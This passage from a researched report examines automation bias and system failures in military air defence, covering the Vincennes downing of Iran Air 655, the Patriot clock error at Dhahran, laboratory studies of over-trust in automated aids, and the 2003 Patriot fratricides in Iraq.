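The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily on a nearly straight course and transmitting the Mode III code that Bandar Abbas had assigned. It was inside a published airway 20 miles wide, about three miles from the centre line. All of this fitted an airliner but did not prove that it was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes and used every IFF mode. The ship's automatic rules did not contribute to the mistake. One rule labelled high tracks as assumed enemies only if they flew at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed. No aircraft set off any of the automatic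 alerts during the engagement.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information, so the case is not a simple example of over-trust in automation. A crew that accepted everything on the main display would have believed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting an ordinary transponder code. The officer who advised Rogers had the correct altitude on the read-out in front of him, but he instead believed the sailors who were reporting a descent. He testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

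Two officers outside the Vincennes did trust Aegis too much. Commander David Carlson captained USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away with an older radar. According to Cox, he decided that the contact was an airliner but did not report it because he assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture. (Fogarty records only that Carlson considered it no threat to his ship.) The admiral who agreed to Rogers's request had no working data link, so he could not check the track himself. Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis among the admiral's reasons. Both men trusted the Vincennes's report partly because the ship had Aegis, but the system's own data contradicted that report.

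Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, use Flight 655 as one example of how air-defence systems have made human control meaningless. They argue that the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate. The shortage of time on the Vincennes supports this argument, but other parts of the case do not. Rogers had enough control to hold his fire at 20 miles, against his stated plan, and people introduced the decisive errors into good data. Removing the people would not obviously have been safer either, because a fully automatic system that followed the order about tracks from Iran could have fired on every departure from Bandar Abbas.

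### A climb reported as a descent

The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude as it changed. An operator had to select the track and read the number on a small display at the console. The display showed only a single number, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember an earlier reading and subtract.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, pushed in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing. *Machine Failing* reports his account that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Aegis went to sea without the indicator.

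The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports over an internal voice circuit. Crist described the reported descent as a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. At the airliner's speed, that would be a dive of about 6,300 feet a minute, but the tapes show it climbing at about 2,000 feet a minute.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out distances that others heard as altitudes, or swapped the two numbers himself. The reported rate fits this well, because the distance to an approaching aircraft falls by one mile for every mile it flies, so anyone who took miles for thousands of feet would get a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. The mistake would also have been hard to notice at first, because the aircraft was at roughly 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away.

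Another explanation involves track numbers. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, while USS Sides, which shared data with it, used 4131. Aegis recognised that the two were the same aircraft and kept 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) reconstructed what might have followed. If the crew asked about 4474 without noticing the change, they would have received data on the jet, which was descending to land on an aircraft carrier. Cox presents this as fact, including a reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. *Machine Failing* treats it as a possibility, and adds that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it reassigned a number.

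The tapes give the theory some support. During the minute after 06:52, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship's message after the shootdown gave the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, but the tapes never show Flight 655 above about 385. The crew could well have attributed data from track 4474 to Flight 655. Fogarty denied that ships had mixed up track numbers, reasoning that no second aircraft had used the number 4131, but that does not rule out confusion over 4474.

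The theory has gaps. The operator who called up 4474 would have seen an altitude of 11,900 feet, but the ship's message gave 7,800 feet and descending. The list of circuits that the ship recorded does not include the internal voice circuit, so no tape can confirm that anyone asked about the old number. The tapes also cannot show what Rogers and his two main advisers had selected on their displays, because that part of Aegis kept no data that investigators could extract.

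A supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was six miles away. Fogarty found from the tapes that it was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it was falling into the sea. Some of the testimony about a descent may therefore describe the aircraft's fall after it was hit. Three other sailors supported the coordinator's account, but Fogarty could not establish that they had reached it independently. One man who reported hearing of a sharp drop had no altitude read-out at his console. Another operator last saw the aircraft at 10,300 feet and never saw it descend.

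Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much this mattered. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe's argument is better as a defence of Rogers than as an explanation of what happened. Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, so he was evidently waiting for more evidence. A dive was the most alarming thing he could have heard.

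### Expectation or overload

After the hearings closed, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, a process the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The coordinator had good reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April.

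The crew's mistakes about the military code, the descent and the excessive speed all made the aircraft look more dangerous, which supports this account. If the crew had simply been too busy, some of their errors would probably have made it look harmless.

*Machine Failing* cites later examinations that blame information overload and awkward displays instead. The timing of the mistaken descent reports supports that explanation. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, some three minutes after the F-14 report. The coordinator was convinced throughout those minutes that he was tracking a fighter, yet the reports still showed a climb. They went wrong only at the end, when he was using every gap in a crowded circuit to call out updates. Both proposed mix-ups also explain why the reports showed a descent without any distortion by the crew. An approaching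 aircraft's distance always falls, and the jet with the old track number happened to be descending.

Other evidence suggests that the crew struggled with its equipment. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and the man now in charge of the air-defence consoles had not finished qualifying for the post. The tapes show that he pressed "engage" more than once without selecting a weapon, and that each time the system gave him the same prompt to select one.

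Expectation better explains why nobody caught the error. Rogers's adviser could have checked the altitude in front of him in a second or two, but people tend to skip such checks when the answer seems obvious, and by then it seemed obvious to almost everyone in the room. Most likely, overload and a poor display produced the false report of a descent, and nobody questioned it because they already believed the aircraft was an F-14. Another minute would probably have exposed the false report, because the altitude readings would have kept rising, but it might not have been enough to correct the F-14 identification, which had already gone uncorrected for almost four minutes.

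The Pentagon's remedies addressed both explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. These labels would have helped whichever explanation is right, whereas psychological testing addresses only the crew's reaction to stress. No officer or sailor was disciplined.

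### Patriot's clock at Dhahran

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had good data and did not use it, the Patriot crew at Dhahran had no good data on 25 February 1991. A Scud flew past their battery that day and hit an Army barracks, killing 28 American soldiers.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) shows that the Army used Patriot far outside its original purpose. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 miles an hour), and to run for only a few hours at one site before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the Army put Patriots in fixed positions to stop Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5 (3,750 miles an hour). The battery that failed, Alpha Battery, had been running for more than 100 hours.

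Patriot, like the IFF console on the Vincennes, used a range gate. After the radar first detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should be at the next look and processed only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the gate. If the object was inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could then track and engage it. The system ignored an object outside the gate.

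In simplified form, the prediction is:

new position = last position + velocity × (time now − time of last detection)

The computer counted the time since it had started as a whole number of tenths of a second, then multiplied that number by 0.1 to get seconds. The multiplication introduced an error because 0.1 has no exact binary form. In binary, it is 0.000110011001100…, with the block 0011 repeating forever, just as one third is 0.333… in decimal.

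Patriot's registers held 24 bits, so the computer had to cut off the binary form of 0.1. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) calculates that keeping 23 binary digits after the point gives 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). This is too small by about one part in a million, or about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tenth of a second counted. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had reached 0.3433 seconds.

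An error of a third of a second matters a lot when the target is a ballistic missile. The table below gives GAO's figures for the clock error and the resulting shift of the range gate. The last two columns are calculated from other figures in the same document.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Gate shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
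|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 | 250% |

GAO's distances do not quite match its Scud speed. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, but 3,750 miles an hour is only 1,676. GAO does not explain the difference, which may come from using a round number for speed. The conclusion is unaffected because the percentages come from Israeli measurements, which found a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50%, the point at which Patriot lost a Scud, after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for five times as long.

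### A correction in only some places

The cut-off value of 0.1 does not fully explain the failure. Skeel pointed out that the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If the computer converts both times with the same slightly wrong number, nearly all the error disappears in the subtraction. With t₁ and t₂ as the true times, it gets:

t₂(1 − 2⁻²⁰) − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − 2⁻²⁰)

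For pulses a second apart, the calculated interval is wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres. The battery could have run for months without this error causing it to lose a target.

According to Skeel, the cancellation stopped because of an improvement. When the Army sent Patriot to the Gulf, programmers changed the software several times to deal with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a more accurate way of converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then sometimes subtracted an old-style time from a more accurate one:

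t₂ − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + t₁ × 2⁻²⁰

The last term is the total error since the computer started, which is 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The small inaccuracy behind it had been harmless for years, but it became dangerous when programmers corrected half of it.

Skeel does not name a source for this, and GAO does not mention it, but he is probably right because GAO's table makes sense only if the errors did not cancel. In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) reached a compatible conclusion by different reasoning, arguing that either a proper numerical format or the use of relative time would have prevented the failure. Ladkin also writes of a badly aimed interceptor, but GAO clearly states that Alpha Battery never engaged the Scud.

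This makes Dhahran a purer case of machine error than the Vincennes. Semi-automatic mode would not have helped, because the computer displayed no target for the crew to authorise, and nothing suggests that they ignored contrary evidence. Missing an attack because the automation did not flag it looks like an omission error, but even a sceptical operator would have needed to know about the clock problem to do better.

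### "Very long run times"

People outside the battery knew about the problem. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders on their Patriots. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama and showed the 20% shift after eight hours.

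The office corrected the software in response to the warning and released a new version on 16 February. But its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other units did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They never used the data to calculate when the system would stop tracking Scuds, although this required only simple arithmetic.

On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way. The message did not define "very long", so a crew whose system had been running for a day could reasonably have thought the warning did not apply to them. Alpha Battery's system had been running for 100 hours when the attack came, so its final run must have begun on about the day of the message.

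Restarting the computer was also a simple temporary remedy. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift below about 20% and put the system out of action for less than five minutes a day. A crew that expected Scuds at any moment had some reason to avoid even short gaps, but only if it believed the system worked the rest of the time. The officials who could have corrected that belief did not think more detailed guidance was necessary.

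The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Installing an update also required shutting a battery down for an hour or two, and the Army issued six updates during the conflict. Alpha Battery therefore had only vague advice to protect it during its last four days of running, although the office had the numbers to make that advice precise.

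*Machine Failing* blames the accident on the distance between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers. The Israeli warning complicates that view, since information from the field did reach the people who maintained the software, and they acted on it within five days. But they lacked an accurate idea of how units were using the system. Asking the batteries in Saudi Arabia how long they ran their systems would have shown that the Israeli case was not unusual.

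Correct timing might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel noted that others had raised serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to make sure long running times caused no other problems.

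## 1990s to 2016: laboratory studies of over-trust in automated advice

Investigators could not rerun the seven minutes aboard the Vincennes with a clearer display or a calmer crew, so they had to guess which change would have mattered. From the early 1990s, psychologists studied similar mistakes in simple simulations, where they could change one thing at a time. They gave people an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, left the correct information on the screen, and counted how often people used that information. Most of the tasks were based on work in cockpits and hospitals, and many of the participants were students.

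### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Some of the first measurements came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who ran two experiments in which a total of 40 volunteers worked at a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, the volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked the engine gauges for malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch any malfunctions the monitor missed. The monitor detected a constant share of malfunctions for one group, either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between these two rates every ten minutes for the other group.

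Volunteers whose monitor varied in reliability caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose monitor had constant reliability caught 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the monitor's reliability changed. They could evidently see the malfunctions, but stopped looking for them when they had other work and the monitor behaved predictably.

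The study compared constant with changing reliability, so it does not show that accurate aids are worse than poor ones. Its result does fit the scepticism of the Soviet early-warning crews, who were used to false alarms.

### The same events with and without an aid

In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), Mosier and Skitka described automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people use the automation's output instead of searching carefully for information. But people also miss things without automation, so researchers needed to compare the same events with and without an aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published such a comparison in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

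Eighty students each worked through 100 events in a little over an hour, or one every 40 seconds on average. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so students who looked too late missed the event.

Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

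| Type of event | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | no instructions to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap in performance should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. The students with the aid still did better overall, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong.

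The figures also give a rough idea of how bad an aid can get before people are better off without it. Students with the aid scored about 12.7 percentage points higher on the events it handled correctly, and about 51.6 points lower on the 12 it got wrong. If x is the share of events on which the aid fails, the gain and the loss balance when:

12.7 × (1 − x) = 51.6 × x

This gives an x of about 20%, compared with 12% in the experiment. The calculation assumes that people would trust a worse aid just as much, which is plausible only if they did not notice it was worse. It also counts every mistake equally. If a mistake on an event the aid gets wrong is ten times as harmful as one on an ordinary event, the break-even point falls to about 2.4%, and the aid in the experiment would have done more harm than good. A similar weighting may be reasonable for a weapon whose wrong outputs lead to friendly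 fire.

### Why people follow a wrong output

One explanation is that people avoid mental work when they can. Romeo and Conti (2025) connect automation bias to this "cognitive miser" hypothesis in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the aid is wrong. In the 1999 experiment, 6 of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so a student who checked them all would have found about one error for every 16 checks. Each check was easy, though, because the student only had to look at another part of the same screen.

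Parasuraman and his colleagues' results suggest that people also move their attention to other tasks. If so, Skitka's students should have done better at the tracking task when they had the aid, but they did not do significantly better, and they found the session just as difficult. This counts somewhat against the attention account, although the students may have used the aid as a chance to rest. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) nevertheless gave attention the central role and argued that poor monitoring and poor decisions are overlapping results of the same processes.

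Explaining over-trust as a failure of attention leaves open whether people fail to look at the contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. Skitka designed further experiments around this question, presenting the automated and ordinary information equally prominently. The answer matters for design because putting an aircraft's altitude beside its label helps an operator who would not otherwise have looked at it, but may do little for one who sees the number and assumes it must be wrong.

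People may also treat the aid as partly responsible for the outcome. Students who said it let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations do not show which came first, and because the students were asked about this after the session, some may have been justifying what they had already done. The figures also come from only 39 people.

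Trust learned from a long run of correct outputs seems the most obvious explanation, but it does not fit the students' beliefs very well. On average they thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when the real figure was 94%. They were following a machine that they underrated, against gauges that they knew were always right. A habit of pressing the button when prompted explains this better than a mistaken belief about accuracy. Beliefs still seem to have made some difference, since students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka's text draws the opposite conclusion at one point, but the correlations in the table are negative and concern the aid's estimated failures.)

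These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not separate them cleanly. An operator might check every label for a week, find nothing wrong, and then use the time for something else. The operator would then be saving effort, attending to another task, and relying on past experience all at once.

### Why a more accurate aid can have harder errors to catch

Romeo and Conti describe a paradox in an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016): a more accurate aid can make automation bias more likely, because users trust it more and check its outputs less. Part of the reason is that checking an accurate aid rarely reveals an error. An operator who carefully checks 50 outputs has a 61% chance of finding no errors if the aid is 99% accurate, compared with about 0.5% if it is 90% accurate.

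A more accurate aid can lead to fewer mistakes even when its operators check it less well. Suppose operators catch 80% of the errors made by a 90% accurate aid, but only 30% of those made by a 99% accurate one. These catch rates are close to those of Parasuraman's two groups, though he made a different comparison. In 1,000 outputs, the first aid makes 100 errors and its operators miss 20. The second makes 10 errors and its operators miss 7.

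If the battle changes and the better aid's accuracy falls to 90%, but its operators still catch only 30% of its errors, 70 of every 100 errors get through. That is more than three times as many as with the aid that was always 90% accurate. A good record within a system's design limits can therefore weaken the human check that is supposed to protect people when the system is used outside those limits.

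The 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same danger in machine learning. A medical system that is usually reliable may confidently predict a low risk of cancer in a case unlike those in its training data, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

Experience with errors could correct over-trust. Romeo and Conti note that failures, particularly the first one, can greatly reduce trust in an automated system. But people can learn from a failure only if they find out about it. A battery's crew soon learns that it has missed a Scud, but the people who approved a building as a target may not find out for months, or ever, that its label was wrong.

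### Time pressure and the difficulty of checking

Cummings (2004) applied these findings to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. She argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once they accept a computer's solution as correct, and that time pressure can make this worse. Her cases included missile retargeting, in which an operator redirects a cruise missile in flight to a target that has just appeared.

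Suppose the operator has several missiles in the air and two minutes to choose one to divert. An aid could list only each missile's remaining fuel, distance and current target, or it could also recommend a missile. The recommendation saves time, but it also makes it easy to skip comparing the missiles and to overlook facts missing from the software, such as a change in the importance of a missile's original target.

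Cummings thought high levels of automation were inadvisable for time-critical command when conditions change and the aid cannot be perfectly reliable. This advice is sensible for choosing a missile in two minutes, but less useful against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm the crew.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on health care, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who would get 20% of such cases wrong without the aid would get about 25% wrong with it. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid missed nearly 14 times as many of the unannounced events as those without it. The difference may be mostly due to the tasks, since students hardly ever missed a red gauge when they were watching for it themselves, whereas doctors make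 many mistakes in difficult cases even without bad advice.

Goddard and colleagues listed workload, task complexity and time pressure as conditions that can increase over-reliance. They also thought that changes to the aid's design could reduce it, such as moving the advice to a different place on the screen, updating the confidence level shown with each output, or giving information instead of a recommendation.

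The reviews do not fully agree on workload. Parasuraman and Manzey tied complacency to having several tasks that compete for attention. According to Romeo and Conti, however, Lyell and Coiera found that people also over-rely on automation when they have only one task, and that over-reliance depends more on total mental load than on the number of tasks. In Lyell and Coiera's account, the most important factor is how hard the output is to verify. An operator can check a gauge at a glance, but a doctor may have to combine a dozen findings to check a diagnosis, which can be overwhelming even without other tasks.

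If Lyell and Coiera are right, giving a targeting crew fewer duties may not be enough to prevent over-trust. Comparing a track with a flight corridor is fairly simple. A reviewer checking whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in a database may need recent imagery, local knowledge and another analyst, and may find it much easier to accept the record.

The evidence on fatigue is also inconsistent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift as one of the times when people are least likely to catch errors, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review includes a study that does not fit this claim. Tired people may check less because they have less energy, or more because they know they are tired.

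### Training, a second person and accountability

Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked in crews of one or two. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they must. A third group was also told that they must check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

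Neither the prompt nor the second person reduced either kind of error. Students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 for those told only that they could check and 3.3 for those told that they must. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because nothing reminds people to check when an alert is missing.

The result for pairs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers gave the second student a workload of 75 multiplication problems to solve while monitoring the screen. A second person with no other duties might have caught more. But real crews tend to have other duties, and Skitka reported that automation bias also appeared in a related NASA simulation with two-pilot crews.

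Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 2023 paper *Check the box!*, about software for selecting job applicants, gives a more positive account, noting that students who learned about the bias did better. Skitka's numbers fit both descriptions. Telling students about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third, a worthwhile improvement for such an easy measure, but those students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

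The results on accountability conflict more clearly. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulation study in which making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-type pilots in 1998, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors.

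Professional pilots may already feel responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter's demand adds little. Careful people may also both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case making others feel more accountable would not help. Either way, a rule making the operator formally responsible for every shot would probably not bring much improvement.

### Professionals and combat crews

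Trained crews might do better than the students in these experiments. The students had two five-minute practice trials, worked for course credit, and faced no serious consequences for pressing the wrong button. Someone with years of training in reading radar tracks might notice a contradiction immediately.

The pilot studies partly address this objection. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who flew aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits were also open to automation-related errors. These pilots were also likely to falsely remember seeing cues they had expected, which resembles the testimony from the Vincennes about an aircraft in a dive. Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus and Boeing designs and similarly argue that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

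More recent medical evidence gives a better idea of how much expertise helps. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right or wrong |
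|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% when right, 19.8% when wrong |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% when right, 24.8% when wrong |
| Very experienced | 82.3% when right, 45.5% when wrong |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. According to the review, these figures do not predict how readers would perform with a real product, because the system was simulated and its error rate was high. Experience does not always help; Mosier found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

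The experiments may overstate or understate the problem for a missile crew. A crew has far stronger reasons to be careful than a student does, and may have another radar or a headquarters to consult. But a real system may go weeks without an obvious error, and its operators may have been trained to trust it, as Patriot crews had been before 2003. A student who follows a wrong prompt is also making a clearer mistake than most operators do, because the experimenters had guaranteed that the gauges were right. A crew can have no such guarantee about its other sensors, so accepting a doubtful label is sometimes reasonable.

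The error rates from these experiments should therefore not be applied to air defence. There is much stronger support for the more general finding that people with relevant training sometimes follow a wrong output despite visible evidence against it. Horowitz and Kahn, and researchers at West Point, later ran tests closer to the military task, studying target identification with AI advice.

Newer reviews mostly keep the older findings and add to them. Romeo and Conti examined 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They confirmed some of the earlier results, but thought that trust and limited attention did not fully explain automation bias. Users' knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, and the difficulty of verifying an output also mattered. Over-reliance also occurs with systems that give more than short labels or alerts. *The unintended negative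 consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when using a large language model.

Romeo and Conti found that explaining an AI system's advice often fails to improve accuracy and can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. This is surprising because advice that comes with reasons should in theory be easier to check. They recommend designs that get users to verify the advice independently, because putting more effort into verification reduces complacency. A crew with 50 seconds per track can make that effort only by taking time from other tracks.

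## 2003: Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in Iraq

In March and April 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating Patriot batteries acted on incorrect target labels and shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Between these two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned air-defence role in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A crew therefore had no reason to fire at a jet that the system correctly labelled as an aircraft. Each shootdown followed the system's mislabelling of a friendly jet as one of these two types of missile.

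### Millions of chances for a rare error

Multiplying the 41,000 coalition flights by the 60 or so batteries gives 2.46 million possible pairings, in line with the Board's estimate of millions of chances for a rare error. This figure is only a rough guide, because the batteries were in eight countries, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), and no flight passed all of them. But a radar also scans the same aircraft many times as it flies past, and each scan is another chance to mislabel it.

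Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, a rate too low for most peacetime tests to detect. At that rate, a pilot who flew 30 missions would have about a 0.15% chance of being shot down. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of its engagements.

This argument explains why an accident was likely somewhere, but the errors in Iraq also tended to cluster, as errors with a shared cause do. A Tornado with a failed transponder could look suspicious to every battery it approached, and the same units saw large numbers of false missile tracks.

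### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, just after it began its descent, at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It was still 22 March in London, so accounts give both dates. The main public record is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries.

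The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They had about one minute to decide what to do. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired. The board found that they had complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The criteria Patriot's computer used to classify anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many kinds available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them, much like the diving pilot in the invented example near the start of this report. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A tighter rule might have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had, but it would probably have been better in a war with so many friendly flights and so few enemy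 missiles.

Patriot also treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that an object was a hostile missile, so a failed transponder made that classification more likely and then appeared to confirm it. The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning.

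The airmen had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure. A British missile unit at the base, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, had not reported a problem either. With no warning, everyone involved could reasonably assume that the equipment worked.

All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded and so could not try it. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Having the codes might not have saved this aircraft, because a power failure could have disabled its whole transponder, including Mode 1.

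**Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they did not have a wider picture of the airspace. This may also be why they lacked the identification codes. The board thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado, ZG710, as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Planners also had incomplete information, and wrote the return procedures that the Tornado followed without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

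McCarthy (2013) studied the case in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, using a method for finding mismatches between what people believe about a process and what is happening. The Tornado shootdown fits this approach well because the airmen believed their transponder was working, the planners' routes ignored the batteries, and the soldiers believed a missile was about to hit them. Each group could follow its own rules and still contribute to the accident.

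Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and the speed of the automated action were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. The British findings do not support this, because a working transponder would have prevented the shot without any change to the automation. The British defence minister Caplin's (2004) statement to Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" fits the evidence better.

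### The F-16

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy system. Nobody was hurt.

This mistake reversed the other two, because a pilot took a friendly battery for an enemy one. Pilots would expect an enemy battery to lock its radar onto them just before it fired, and they often did not know where the friendly batteries were. *Machine Failing* quotes one pilot who complained that "those guys were locking us up on a regular basis". If friendly batteries routinely set off these warnings, a warning was poor evidence of an enemy, but a pilot who waited to find out could die. *Machine Failing* reports that the F-16 destroyed the battery, although the pilot it quotes mentions the loss of only one radar.

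### False missiles before the F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew the F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, described skies with more than 1,000 aircraft a day in his last e-mail home. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns. By then he had heard about the Tornado, but probably not that Patriot radars were also showing missiles that did not exist.

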